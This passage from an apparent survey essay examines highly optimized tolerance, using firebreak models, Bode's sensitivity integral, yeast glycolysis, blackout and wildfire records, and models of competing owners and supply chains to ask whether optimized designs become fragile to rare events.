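A stray tree in a firebreak lets fire through whether the forest is divided evenly or tuned to the sparks, because both layouts depend equally on thin firebreaks. Wider firebreaks or fewer trees would protect against such flaws, so the sensitivity to them comes from dense planting with minimal barriers and has little to do with fitting the layout to the sparks.

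Doyle's control example passes the test too. A cruder controller for the same two-variable system is much safer than the LQG controller against one kind of modeling error and somewhat less safe against another. The cruder design is a PID controller, the ordinary industrial type, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Tuned by a simple standard rule, it stays stable whenever the control is more than about a third as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. The LQG controller with q and σ both equal to 1 stays stable only between about 0.92 and 1.06 times the assumed strength. But the PID controller becomes unstable if the measurements arrive about 0.08 time units late, while the LQG controller tolerates a delay of about 0.13.

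## How much performance must be given up to avoid disasters?

The owner in the woodland example could avoid the loss of 12.49 in the valley by splitting the firebreaks equally, but that would more than double the expected loss, from 0.819 to 2. Some of the many designs between these two give most of the protection with a small part of the increase in expected loss. In control engineering, however, some fragility remains whatever the designer does.

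### Cheap insurance in the forest model

Newman, Girvan and Farmer changed the designer's goal in the forest model. Their designer maximizes average utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for the person who has to live with it. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the utility is

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α.

Here α describes the designer's attitude to risk and is not the tail exponent. When α is 1, maximizing utility is the same as minimizing expected loss. When α is below 1, large losses count for more than in proportion to their size. Compared with a fire that burns a tenth of the forest, one that burns half is 5 times as bad when α is 1, about 19 times as bad when α is −3, and about 45 times as bad when α is −5. If α is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. Newman, Girvan and Farmer call this risk-averse approach "constrained optimization with limited deviations" (COLD).

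In two dimensions, the best patch size s at a place with spark probability p satisfies

p × s^(3/2) × (1 − s)^(α−1) = λ,

where λ is the same everywhere. With α = 1 this is the earlier rule for patch sizes. With a negative α, the last factor on the left grows without limit as s approaches 1, so no patch can cover the whole forest. Suppose the patches where sparks are most common cover 1% of the forest. Where sparks are 10, 100 and 1,000 times rarer, the patches in the HOT design cover about 4.6%, 22% and 100% of it. With α = −3 they cover 4.2%, 15% and 34%. The small patches hardly change, but the large ones shrink a lot, and this cuts off the power law. With α = −5, fire sizes follow the HOT power law over only about 20% of their range.

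Avoiding disasters reduced the average yield only slightly. On a 128 × 128 grid with sparks distributed in a bell curve, the average yield was 0.904 in the HOT design, 0.900 with α = −3 (0.4% lower) and 0.888 with α = −5 (1.8% lower). The combined loss to fires and firebreaks, which was 0.096 in the HOT design, was about 4% higher with α = −3 and 17% higher with α = −5.

### Insuring the three strips

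In the woodland example, suppose the owner minimizes the average of (1 + l)² instead of the average of the loss l. Since 1 + l = 1/r, this means minimizing Σ pᵢ/rᵢ², and the best shares of the firebreaks are proportional to the cube roots of the probabilities instead of their square roots. The roadside share falls from 0.703 to 0.593, and the remote share rises from 0.074 to 0.132.

| What the owner minimizes | Roadside loss | Hillside loss | Remote loss | Expected loss |
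|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of l | 0.42 | 3.50 | 12.49 | 0.819 |
| Average of (1 + l)² | 0.69 | 2.64 | 6.56 | 0.921 |
| Average of (1 + l)³ | 0.89 | 2.36 | 4.81 | 1.058 |
| Largest loss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Squaring cuts the largest loss almost in half and raises the expected loss by 12.5%. Small shifts of resources near the HOT optimum hardly change the expected loss, but it rises faster as the design moves further away. Reducing the largest loss from 12.49 to 6.56 adds about 0.017 to the expected loss per unit of reduction, while reducing it from 4.81 to 2 adds about 0.33 per unit.

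With many closely spaced events, squaring would raise the tail exponent from 1 to 2. Very large losses would become much rarer but would still follow a power law, whereas COLD cuts the tail off. The cautious owner also loses more than necessary in nine fires out of ten, because the loss from a fire by the road rises from 0.42 to 0.69. The owner benefits only in the other fires.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer suggested that COLD designs would also hold up better against gaps in firebreaks and changes in where sparks land, because their largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this conjecture. In the woodland example, the squared design does hold up better than the HOT design when the assumed probabilities are wrong. Its expected loss is lower once about 1.7 percentage points of probability have moved from the road to the valley, which makes a valley fire about 2.7 times as likely as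 the owner assumed. If the road and the valley have swapped probabilities, the squared design loses 6.15 on average, about half as much as the HOT design but still three times as much as the equal split.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer note that avoiding disasters could require giving up more performance in other models, including the PLR model, and in a forest where firebreaks are expensive. They also compare their forest to a classic gambling problem, in which the sacrifice is much larger. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of her money, with a 60% chance of winning as much as she stakes and a 40% chance of losing it. Betting everything each time maximizes the average outcome. After ten rounds the average is about 6.2 times her starting money, but she has a 99.4% chance of being bankrupt. If she bets a fifth of her money each time, she can never lose all of it, but the average is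 only about 1.5 times what she started with. Most gamblers would still prefer the smaller bets.

### Bode's integral

The engineer Hendrik Bode discovered a stricter limit for designers who use feedback. A driver holding a car straight in a gusty wind can correct for most of the wind's effect if the wind changes slowly. If it changes direction every second or so, a correction for one gust may arrive just as the next gust pushes the car in the same direction as the correction, and the car swerves more than it would have with the wheel held still.

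To make this exact, engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of waves of different frequencies ω, measured in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3). For each frequency, the loop gain L describes how a wave changes in one trip around the feedback loop, including how much it grows or shrinks and how late it returns. The sensitivity function is

S = 1/(1 + L).

The sensitivity function is S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain. Its size |S| is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. If L is 9, feedback reduces the disturbance to a tenth. If the correction comes back at half strength and half a cycle late, L is −0.5 and |S| is 2, so feedback doubles the disturbance. If L reaches −1, the loop is on the edge of instability. The distance between L and −1 is 1/|S|, so when |S| is large, a small error in the designer's model can make the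 system unstable.

Bode's sensitivity integral, which Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, set out with its extensions, is

∫ ln|S| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. It holds for linear feedback if the system is stable without control and L has at least two more poles than zeros, which means that L shrinks at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. A loop that fades this fast returns its corrections about half a cycle late at some frequencies, where they add to the disturbance. Feedback makes ln|S| negative where it reduces disturbances, and the integral requires an equal area where ln|S| is positive and disturbances grow.

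For example, suppose a controller reduces disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies below 1. The area under ln |S| over that range is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If the controller can spread the amplification evenly between 1 and 10, |S| is about 1.3 in that range. If it can only use the range from 1 to 2, |S| is 10.

In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) explained why designers cannot, in practice, make the amplification unnoticeable by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies. Keeping |S| just above 1 over a wide range requires precise control of the loop across that whole range, but real sensors, computers and machinery respond predictably only up to a certain frequency, which he called the available bandwidth. He also suggested calling the integral of ln|S| "dirt", because a control designer can move it but never get rid of it, like someone digging a ditch.

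The balance is not always zero, even for linear feedback. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², where s is the complex frequency variable. This loop has only one more pole than zeros, and its integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. But the gain of a physical loop falls quickly beyond its available bandwidth, so the usual condition is reasonable.

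### Unstable systems

If the system is unstable without control, the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable deviations. This is positive, so there must be more amplification than reduction. Stein illustrates this with a stick balanced upright on a hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and a person can control either only up to about two cycles per second. Spreading the amplification evenly over that range gives the lowest possible peak of |S|, which by Stein's formula is about 2.2 for a stick one meter long, 4.8 for 25 centimeters and 12 for 10 centimeters. No technique can lower these peaks, which is why people can't balance a pencil on a fingertip.

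The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, had the same difficulty. Its designers made it unstable on purpose because a stable airplane needs a tail that pushes down against the lift of the wings, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29 was only slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but at subsonic speeds its deviations could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about an eighth of a second. Bending of the fuselage and the limited rate at which the computers sampled the sensors kept the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated that |S| had to reach at least about 1.75 at some frequencies. By the same formula, a stable airplane with the same hardware would have needed a peak of only about 1.08. Several teams tried to design a controller that met the standard military stability margins, but none succeeded, and the airplane needed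 an exemption to fly.

### Sugar and yeast

Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, found a similar constraint in glycolysis, the process by which cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of their work. The first steps of glycolysis use two molecules of ATP and the later steps make four. When ATP runs low, the cell speeds up the first steps, which worsens the shortage before the later steps replace the ATP.

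Their model has two variables, the amount of ATP and the amount of intermediate products. The cell controls ATP production by having ATP slow the first reaction, with strength h. The speed k of the later reaction depends on how much enzyme the cell makes and how efficient the enzyme is. In the simplest version, a lasting 1% rise in demand lowers ATP by 1/(h − 1) percent, so stronger control makes the drop smaller. But ATP settles to a steady level only if h − 1 is less than k. If k is 3, a 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by 10% with h = 2 and by 5% with h = 3. With h = 4 the drop would be only 3.3%, but ATP oscillates instead of settling.

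This calculation assumes a control strength that never changes. Chandra and colleagues then proved a limit for every linear controller acting on the first reaction, however complicated. In the simplest version of the model, the peak of |S| is at least

(k + γ)/(k − γ),

where γ is the rate at which deviations grow without control. The minimum peak is about 1.35 if k is 5, 1.55 if k is 3 and 2.41 if k is 1. The limit is severe because the wrong-way start confines the amplification to frequencies below roughly k, so the controller can't spread it thinly. The cell can reduce the peak by making more enzyme or by adding a second control on the later reaction, but both use resources. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations have no purpose and are a side effect of this trade-off.

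Chandra and colleagues tested the idea by creating conditions that should make k small. They grew yeast in ethanol, starved it briefly and then switched it suddenly to glucose without oxygen. Some cells fluctuated before settling, with a period close to the 36 seconds measured earlier by others in cell suspensions. Cells grown in glucose did not fluctuate. This matches the predicted direction of the effect, but the experiment did not measure |S| or show that any cell was at the limit. No single cell kept oscillating under any condition tested. Sustained oscillations in yeast had appeared only in cell extracts and dense suspensions. *The return of metabolism*, a review of research on glycolysis, notes that cells in a population may synchronize through acetaldehyde, and Chandra and colleagues say that such suspensions need more study.

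### Why both results hold

In COLD, rare events have little weight in the average, so protecting against them raises the expected loss only slightly. Bode's integral, by contrast, contains no probabilities and counts every frequency equally, whether or not disturbances occur there. A designer can therefore put the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are weak and greatly reduce the expected loss.

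The controller reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size at frequencies below 1 and multiplies them by about 1.3 at frequencies between 1 and 10. If 99% of the disturbance power is below 1 and the rest is between 1 and 10, the controller reduces the power of the deviations to about 2.7% of what it would be without control. If all the disturbances move into the upper range, the power rises to about 167% of the uncontrolled level, which is 63 times what the designer planned for. This meets the condition in claim B, because the optimized system does worse under unplanned disturbances than it would with its controller switched off.

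Whether a real system is more like the forest or the X-29 depends largely on whether its protection is in place before a disturbance or reacts to it. Firebreaks, flood walls and stocks of spare parts are in place beforehand, and a planner can shift them towards rare events, often with little loss of performance. Automatic pilots, thermostats and warehouses that reorder based on recent sales react to what they measure, so delays can turn their corrections into new disturbances. A power grid has both kinds of protection, since its spare lines are in place beforehand and its generators continually adjust to demand.

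*Sensitivity Function Trade-offs for Networks with a String Topology* (2018) describes limits for networks that grow as a string, like a line of cars that each adjust to the one in front. These limits are far more severe than those for a single feedback loop, and such networks can develop large accordion-like movements.

### Is fragility conserved?

Bode's integral is a theorem about ln|S| for linear feedback under stated conditions. It also applies approximately to small disturbances in many nonlinear systems, because most smooth systems behave almost linearly near a steady state. It does not establish a universal law that making a system more robust in one way must make it more fragile in another.

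The theorem assumes that a controller has no information about the future. Chandra and colleagues point out that organisms can greatly ease the limit by anticipating regular changes, such as daily rhythms, or by sensing things at a distance. A driver who sees trees bending ahead can start correcting before the gust arrives. The limit also depends on the hardware. More bandwidth lets the designer spread the amplification over a wider range of frequencies, and redesigning an airplane to be stable removes the extra amplification that instability requires.

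Large disturbances can do more harm than the linear theory predicts, because real equipment has limited force and speed. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, the airplane followed small commands, but slightly larger ones made its control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and it went out of control. He reported that press accounts blamed a similar limit for the 1989 crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter prototype, though the official findings were not yet out.

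No such conservation law holds in the forest model, where firebreaks that take up little of a very large grid keep every fire tiny, or in the PLR model, where more resources reduce every loss at once. Even with fixed resources, a badly designed system may be able to improve in several ways before it faces any trade-off.

In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, Csete and Doyle (2002) use Lego bricks to support the broader idea that designs involve trade-offs. Smooth bricks without studs would fit together in any arrangement but would fall apart easily. Glued bricks would be stronger, but children couldn't reuse them. Toys molded in one piece would be even stronger and even harder to reuse. None of these alternatives is better than the standard brick in every way. The comparison makes trade-offs seem plausible, but it covers only three alternatives and doesn't show that a better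 brick is impossible.

Alderson and Doyle list hard limits besides Bode's, including Shannon's on communication and Turing's on computation. They call these limits "a poor foundation for an integrated theory of robustness" because each depends on separate assumptions, though they hope that someone will unify them. *Towards a theory of biological robustness* (Kitano, 2007) likewise said that biology had no unified mathematical account of robustness. Chandra and colleagues say that the hard limits can extend to nonlinear systems with more complicated definitions and proofs, but that many questions remain open.

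## Do real fires, blackouts and web traffic match the theory?

The PLR model predicts that the distribution of loss sizes has a tail exponent of 1 for a document cut into files and 1/2 for a forest cut into patches. Fire agencies, utilities and computer scientists have long lists of real events, so researchers can check these numbers.

### The first comparison

Doyle and Carlson first tested the model in the paper that introduced it. They compressed one of their own papers with Huffman coding, a standard method that comes close to Shannon's optimum, and recorded the lengths of the code words. They also used the sizes of 130,000 web file transfers to 591 users at Boston University in 1994 and 1995, and the areas of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995.

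For each set, they plotted the number of events of at least a given size against that size, on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten. On such a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line that drops α steps for every step to the right.

Doyle and Carlson set β to 0 for data compression, 1 for the web and 2 for fires, based on the arguments about code words and geometry rather than a fit to these plots. They did fit the constant c and the resource total R, which shift the curve and set the size at which it begins to bend. They took the number of events and the largest size from the records. None of these four values changes the slope of the straight part of the tail, so the theory predicted that slope without being fitted to it.

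The curves followed the data closely. For the fires, β = 3/2 fit clearly worse than β = 2, and three other fire records also matched β = 2. The prediction could easily have failed, because the available theories give very different exponents for fires.

| Model | Tail exponent for fires | How common fires at least 1,000 times larger are |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SOC forest-fire model | 0.15 | 35% |
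| PLR model, β = 2 | 0.50 | 3% |
| PLR model, β = 3/2 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Continuous forest model | 1.50 | 0.003% |

The fire records have exponents of about 0.5.

The model derives its exponent by assuming a designer who minimizes expected loss. Doyle and Carlson concede that neither the web data nor the forest data "arose from a purposeful global optimization of resource allocations". They reply that each record pools many websites or forests, so the fit will still be good if these depart from the optimum in unrelated ways. They add that a website far from the optimum would be an opportunity to apply the theory. That may be true, but then a badly fitting website would not count against the theory.

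Doyle and Carlson also noticed that fires from periods without human intervention, when nobody cut firebreaks to save timber, have roughly the same exponents as recent ones. They suggest that the result needs only a fire that spreads as an expanding front until a road or natural barrier along its edge stops it. This makes the model apply to more fires, but it leaves open what did the optimizing.

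The web data could support a stricter test of the model, which predicts that more popular files are shorter. Doyle and Carlson compared only the overall distribution of file sizes, which can match the model's even if popularity and length are unrelated.

### Wildfires without a designer

Moritz, Morais and colleagues, including Carlson and Doyle, examined natural fires in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005). Four of their fire catalogues (US wildlife lands, Alaska, the Australian Capital Territory and tree rings in the western United States) came from the same 1998 source that Doyle and Carlson had used, so those catalogues' agreement with the exponent of 1/2 was not new evidence.

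The new catalogue, from Los Padres National Forest in California, lists about 800 fires between 1911 and 1995. The median fire burned 0.8 square kilometers and the average fire burned 12. The largest 15 fires, about 2% of the total, account for half of the land burned. The PLR curve with an exponent of 1/2 fits this record well if it also has a cutoff near the size of the largest fire.

The team then ran a simulation called HFire on a map of the Santa Monica Mountains, also in California. HFire calculates how fire spreads between cells 100 meters wide, given the slope, vegetation and weather, and lets burned vegetation grow back in stages. Lightning or people start about eight fires a year at random places. Four times a year, hot, dry Santa Ana winds blow for four days. A fire goes out in any cell where it would spread at less than about 120 meters an hour. The team chose these settings from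 local fire histories and earlier research, and the program does not optimize anything.

The fire sizes from 500 simulated years matched the Los Padres record almost perfectly. Only the two largest fires differed, which makes sense because the largest Los Padres fire covered about as much land as the whole simulated area.

Moritz and colleagues interpret this as support for HOT. They hypothesize that plants and fire have shaped each other for so long that the vegetation now suits the local pattern of fires, so an accurate vegetation map already contains the result of something like optimization. But the simulation also suggests a simpler explanation, that weather and regrowth alone may produce the exponent. HFire spreads ignitions evenly over the map, which in the forest model would give fires of equal size. In HFire, as in the real mountains, the largest fires happen mainly during extreme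 winds. The PLR model leaves out such differences in severity, because its events differ only in their likelihood and in the protection the designer assigned to them. If weather and regrowth alone can give an exponent of 1/2, then finding that exponent in a fire record does not show that anything optimized the landscape.

The team says that no known process selects between whole ecosystems and that its results do not prove HOT is the mechanism. It also writes that "optimization per se is not essential for HOT to apply", since organization through feedback can be enough. If so, fire records cannot test whether optimization causes heavy tails.

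### Two exponents from one theory

Before the PLR model gave an exponent of 1/2 for forests, the continuous version of HOT gave 3/2, which would make very large fires about a thousand times rarer than they are in the records.

Manning and colleagues tried to explain the conflict with their one-dimensional model, in which the exponent is 2 for small events and 1 for large ones. Sparks land on a line and become exponentially less likely along it, and the designer places a limited number of cuts. With a slightly simplified cost, the length of each patch determines the length of the next:

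next length = (e^(λ × length) − 1)/λ,

where λ is the rate at which sparks become less likely. Suppose λ is 1. After a patch of length 0.01, the next has length 0.01005, so patch size changes smoothly, as the continuous model assumes. After a patch of length 1, the next patches have lengths of about 1.7, 4.6 and 96, and the one after that is a number with 42 digits. Here the assumption of smoothness fails completely, and the PLR exponent applies instead. Manning and colleagues argue that records consist mostly of large events, where barriers are sparse, which would explain why the PLR exponent fits them.

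This explains well why the two models disagree, but as evidence about fires it is closer to an after-the-fact repair. It came five years after Doyle and Carlson had found the exponent that fits. It covers only one dimension, while the conflict over fires concerns two. Manning and colleagues say that extending it requires restricting the designer to particular layouts, such as grids.

The explanation also relies on pooling many systems to smooth the tail. When Manning and colleagues pooled simulated systems with slightly different starting cuts, the exponent stayed at 1. They left a fuller analysis of such mixtures for later work.

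Finally, they had no clear example of a real system with the steeper exponent. They suggest this is because few people record small events, and because a designer may not bother to optimize where resources are plentiful. A record with an exponent near 3/2 for small fires and 1/2 for large ones would have independently supported the theory. But the curve that fits the Los Padres record, which is fairly complete down to a tenth of a square kilometer, is instead flatter for small fires and steeper for the largest.

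### Blackouts

A power grid has designers, so it should be a better test than a forest, but it is harder to say what β should be. A grid covers a two-dimensional area, while its lines form a network, and its protection includes relays, spare lines and operators. *An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts* (Stubna and Fowler, 2003) compared the model with 15 years of outages in the western United States and found that working out how resources scale with event size was not straightforward. Geometry therefore does not give the exponent in advance for blackouts, although it did for fires.

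The model matched the megawatts of power lost, but not the number of customers who lost service. Stubna and Fowler concluded that the assumption of optimal allocation does not generally hold when the size of an event can be measured in more than one way. That seems right, since a layout that minimizes lost megawatts may not minimize the number of customers affected. When they changed the model to allow misallocated resources, it fitted both measures reasonably well. But if a model can fit the data with or without optimal allocation, a good fit does not show that the allocation is optimal.

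Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) later analyzed a longer record in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*. It covered 22 years of reports, from 1984 to 2006, and they corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts because utilities must file their reports soon after the event. In the western grid, the tail exponent was 0.98 for power lost and 0.92 for customers affected, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1. The two measures therefore have similar tails, even if they differ for smaller outages.

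An exponent near 1 corresponds to β = 1, the value for cutting a line into pieces. Manning and colleagues count power outages among the model's successes. But nobody derived β = 1 for a grid beforehand, as Doyle and Carlson derived β = 2 for forests, so the match is weaker evidence.

### Straight lines are easy to find

Many distributions look straight on a log-log plot over a limited range. One is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* shows that it can look like a power law when the data cover only a few factors of ten. The review also summarizes work by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who used stricter methods to reanalyze data that earlier researchers had described with power laws. Some of the data sets fit an exponential or log-normal distribution. For others, a power law, sometimes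 with a cutoff, remained possible, but no test could identify a best form.

Even when the data follow a power law, fitting a line to the points can give the wrong exponent. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, generated a million random numbers from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. A straight line fitted to their histogram gave 1.26. A formula that uses every number individually gave 1.500, with an uncertainty of 0.002.

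Doyle and Carlson avoided part of this problem by comparing cumulative counts rather than fitting the slope. But they gave no statistical measure of how well their curves fit, and did not test them against a log-normal distribution.

Researchers have tested blackouts more strictly. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, removed small events that utilities report inconsistently, adjusted the rest for growth in demand and population, and found strong support for a power law. But they compared it with an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, so the better fit shows that the tail is heavy but not that it follows a power law. Carreras and colleagues found acceptable fits to a power law for five of the six combinations of measure and region they tested. The exception was power lost in the eastern grid, which they attribute to a shortage of very large blackouts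 in the data.

The exponent is less certain than the existence of the heavy tail. For the number of customers affected by North American blackouts, Carreras and colleagues found 0.82, Hines and colleagues 1.14, and Clauset and his co-authors 1.3. The teams used overlapping records, but each started the tail at a different size, from 90,000 to 291,000 customers. If the exponent is 0.82, blackouts at least ten times as large are 15% as common, compared with 5% if it is 1.3. In the PLR model, these exponents correspond to values of β from about 0.8 to 1.2.

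This uncertainty weakens claim A only a little, because claim A requires a heavy tail, not an exact power law. It is a bigger problem for the argument that HOT must be the right explanation because it predicts the right exponent.

### Could self-organized criticality explain the same data?

In the standard SOC forest-fire model, trees grow back at random and lightning occasionally burns a whole cluster, which keeps the forest near its critical density. The model's exponent of 0.15 is far from the one in the fire records. Doyle and Carlson count this against SOC, though they acknowledge that the model's inventors did not build it to get the exponent right. Researchers still use the model. According to *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*, a recent study of such models, the standard version is plainly oversimplified but reproduces some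 properties of real wildfires well.

The shapes of large fires count against the simple SOC model, but they do not favor HOT over ordinary fire physics. Clusters at a critical point are ragged fractals full of holes, while the blocks of a HOT forest are compact. Moritz and colleagues report that real fires in the Santa Monica Mountains are fairly compact. The fires in HFire are compact too. A front moving through continuous brush tends to burn a compact area whether or not anything has optimized the landscape.

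The theories also disagree about dimension: a higher dimension makes the tail steeper in models of critical points, while a lower one does in HOT. Doyle and Carlson cite two cases in HOT's favor. As web authors began to use more links, the web became less like a chain of pages, which should lower β, and newer data did have a steeper tail. Brush fires in California matched β = 1 instead of 2, possibly because rugged terrain breaks the land into regions of lower dimension.

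The brush-fire case looks weaker after the Los Padres study. That forest is also rugged Californian brushland, but Moritz and colleagues fitted its fires with β = 2. The cutoff in their curve may explain the difference. The curve steepens near the largest possible fire, and its slope is already 1 at a quarter of that size. A tail that seems to show a lower dimension may therefore only reflect a small region. Neither study measured the terrain's dimension separately from the fires.

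One SOC explanation for blackouts is hard to distinguish from design. Demand grows until parts of the grid fail, engineers strengthen those parts, and the grid stays close to the point where failures spread. Carreras and colleagues favor this type of explanation. If they are right, past blackouts should influence later ones, so they looked for long-term correlations using the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when a series has no long-term correlation and higher when the correlation is positive. For power lost, they found 0.60 in the eastern grid and 0.46 in the western one, which mildly supports their explanation in the east but not in the west. Long-term correlations would not rule out HOT anyway, since engineers who optimize a grid also learn from its failures.

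Carreras and colleagues also warn that some measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. In HOT, moving protection towards common events would also make large events more likely, so operators can take the warning seriously without knowing which theory is correct.

### What the records can test

Records of loss sizes give only indirect support to claim A, that optimized designs have heavy-tailed losses, because they leave out the probabilities and the protection. A direct test would measure all three. In the PLR model with β = 2, land where fires start 1,000 times less often should have a tenth as much firebreak. A forest service could check this by comparing a map of ignitions with a map of its firebreaks. The check would be harder in wild ecosystems because, according to Moritz and colleagues, they have no clear equivalent of the resources that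 a designer would distribute.

The same records hardly test claim B, because a single list of fires pooled over decades contains neither a known change in the disturbances nor a less carefully tuned system for comparison.

The nearest thing to a test of claim B is another HFire experiment. Moritz and colleagues introduced a flammable foreign grass that grows for the first few years after a fire. The grass made fires spread more easily and the fires made room for more grass, a cycle that ecologists worry about in many real regions. Eventually most fires burned almost the whole landscape. But the team did not run the same invasion on a landscape with less organized vegetation, where the grass might have done just as much damage.

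## Does competition push organizations towards fragile designs?

HOT assumes a single designer who knows how likely each disturbance is and wants the smallest average loss. Few large systems have such a designer. Utilities, customers and regulators with separate interests all shape a power grid, and many competing firms make the parts of a car. Competition can reward a design for performing well recently, regardless of how much it would lose in a rare event. Divided ownership also lets each party ignore the damage its choices do to others.

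### Hares and tortoises

Zhou and colleagues studied short-term judgment in their model of evolving forest grids. The model starts with 1,000 random grids of 16 × 16 squares. In every generation each grid leaves two copies, and on average one square in one of the copies changes from planted to empty or from empty to planted. A grid whose yield falls below 0.4 dies. If more than 1,000 grids are left, those with the lowest yields die too.

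Half of the grids are "tortoises" and half are "hares", and they differ only in how the model measures their yield. The model averages a tortoise's yield over every possible spark, weighted by probability. It uses the same random spark for every hare in a generation. Most sparks land near the upper left corner, and by the paper's formula only about one in 100 lands in the lower right half of the grid.

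Both types evolve firebreaks in the upper left, but only the tortoises keep a diagonal firebreak nearer the lower right. Suppose a firebreak takes up 4% of the grid and saves 60% of the grid from one spark in ten. It raises the average yield by 2 percentage points, so tortoises with it do better than those without it. A hare with it scores 4 points lower than its rivals in nine generations out of ten. The lowest scorers die in every generation, so the firebreak will probably vanish from the hare population before a fire starts that it would have contained.

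The period over which designs are evaluated therefore determines which risks they account for. The spark probabilities never change in this model, but a hare in effect plans only for the latest spark. It resembles the woodland owner whose records happen to include no fires in the valley.

To keep both types in the community, the team reserved 50 places for the best grids of each type, whatever their overall rank. During long stretches without a rare spark, the hares fill nearly all the other places and the tortoises shrink to their reserved 50. When a spark lands in the lower right, the hares' yields drop below 0.4 and they fall back to their reserved 50. Both populations then double in each generation until the 1,000 places are full, and the hares take over again. In a run with larger grids, the hares' losses also had a heavier tail than the tortoises', with more very large fires than expected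 from the frequency of smaller ones.

Without reserved places, one type takes over within about ten generations. Neither has evolved much by then, so the type that happened to start with better grids wins. If the tortoises win, they survive indefinitely. If the hares win, they evolve faster and plant more densely, until a rare spark kills them all.

The model favors the tortoises in one respect, because the death threshold applies to a tortoise's average yield and so no single spark can kill one. But the results were similar when the team replaced the tortoises with slowly mutating grids that were scored like hares. Slow mutation exposes a design to many sparks before it changes much, which probably has some of the same effect as a long time horizon.

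The mass deaths also depend on all the hares facing the same spark. If each hare faced its own, rare sparks would kill only a few at a time, and the survivors would soon replace them. Zhou and colleagues say that the model could equally describe competing companies or technologies. If so, it applies best to disturbances that hit a whole industry at once, and to firms whose owners or lenders look only at recent results.

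### Many owners in one forest

In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues changed only the ownership of the forest. They divided a 128 × 128 grid into equal square plots for 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 16,384 owners. The model with one owner is HOT. Each owner knows the lightning probabilities and plants to maximize the expected number of surviving trees on its own plot, minus any planting costs. A program repeatedly revises the owners' plots until the layout approximates a Nash equilibrium, in which no owner can gain by changing its own plot alone.

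Dividing a forest among many owners can make it more vulnerable to fire. Suppose a forest is a line of 10,000 squares, lightning is equally likely to strike any of them, and planting is free. A single owner would leave one square in every 100 empty, and about 98% of the squares would still hold trees after a strike. If each square has its own owner, and one empty square separates two runs of 4,000 trees, that square's owner will plant a tree there because it has a 20% chance of surviving. The tree joins the two runs and raises the average loss by about 3,200 trees, almost all of them other people's. By Vorobeychik and colleagues' formulas, no equilibrium in this forest keeps more than about half of the trees on average.

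On the two-dimensional grid, the density of trees fell rather than rising as the number of owners increased to 1,024, and it was generally above the single owner's density only with 4,096 or more. A single owner puts most firebreaks near the corner where lightning strikes most often, which protects everything beyond them. When the land is divided, owners outside that corner cannot rely on its firebreaks, so they cut their own, often jointly with their neighbors.

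Whether a firebreak is worthwhile depends on the size of the plot. Leaving a row and a column empty along two sides uses 6% of a plot of 32 × 32 squares, 23% of an 8 × 8 plot and 75% of a 2 × 2 plot. With 4,096 owners the plots are 2 × 2, and only owners near the center of the lightning strikes still find firebreaks worthwhile. With 16,384 owners who can plant freely, every square holds a tree and any strike burns the whole forest.

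Adding owners strengthened HOT's claim that losses are heavy-tailed but weakened its claim that they follow a power law. The fire size that only one fire in ten exceeds rose consistently with the number of owners, and with many owners the distribution curved away from a power law. Part of the reason is probably that the places lightning struck most often had less protection than a single owner would have given them.

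But the same mismatch made the forest less sensitive to changes in the lightning. Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the center of the lightning to random places and recalculated the forest's total value. Forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners were much less fragile than the forest with a single owner. With up to about 256 owners, the forest was also worth nearly as much as the single owner's under the original lightning. A moderate number of self-interested owners thus gave the forest extra protection that nobody had planned.

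These owners do not compete as the hares do, because none of them can go bankrupt or take over a neighbor's land. The model isolates the effect of divided responsibility, which does not always make a system more fragile on its own.

### Inventories and cascading shortages

Damage in a supply chain spreads from suppliers to customers, rather than between neighbors as in a forest, and inventories take the place of firebreaks. In *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which each firm makes one good from the goods of six randomly chosen suppliers. No input can replace another, so the scarcest one limits a firm's output. Each firm's productivity varies at random, independently of the others.

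The firms hold stocks as a precaution. A parameter κ measures how much they order beyond the next period's needs. If κ is 0, they order only what they need for the next period, as in just-in-time production. If κ is 2, they aim to keep producing for three periods without deliveries. Stocks spoil over time, so even a firm that uses nothing has to keep reordering.

Without stocks, shortages become more likely at each stage of the supply chain. If each of six suppliers has a 5% chance of running short, their customer has a 26% chance of missing at least one input. If six such customers pass their shortages on to a firm at the next stage, that firm has an 84% chance of missing an input. In the model, firms that run short of inputs also lower their production targets, which reduces their orders and everyone's output further.

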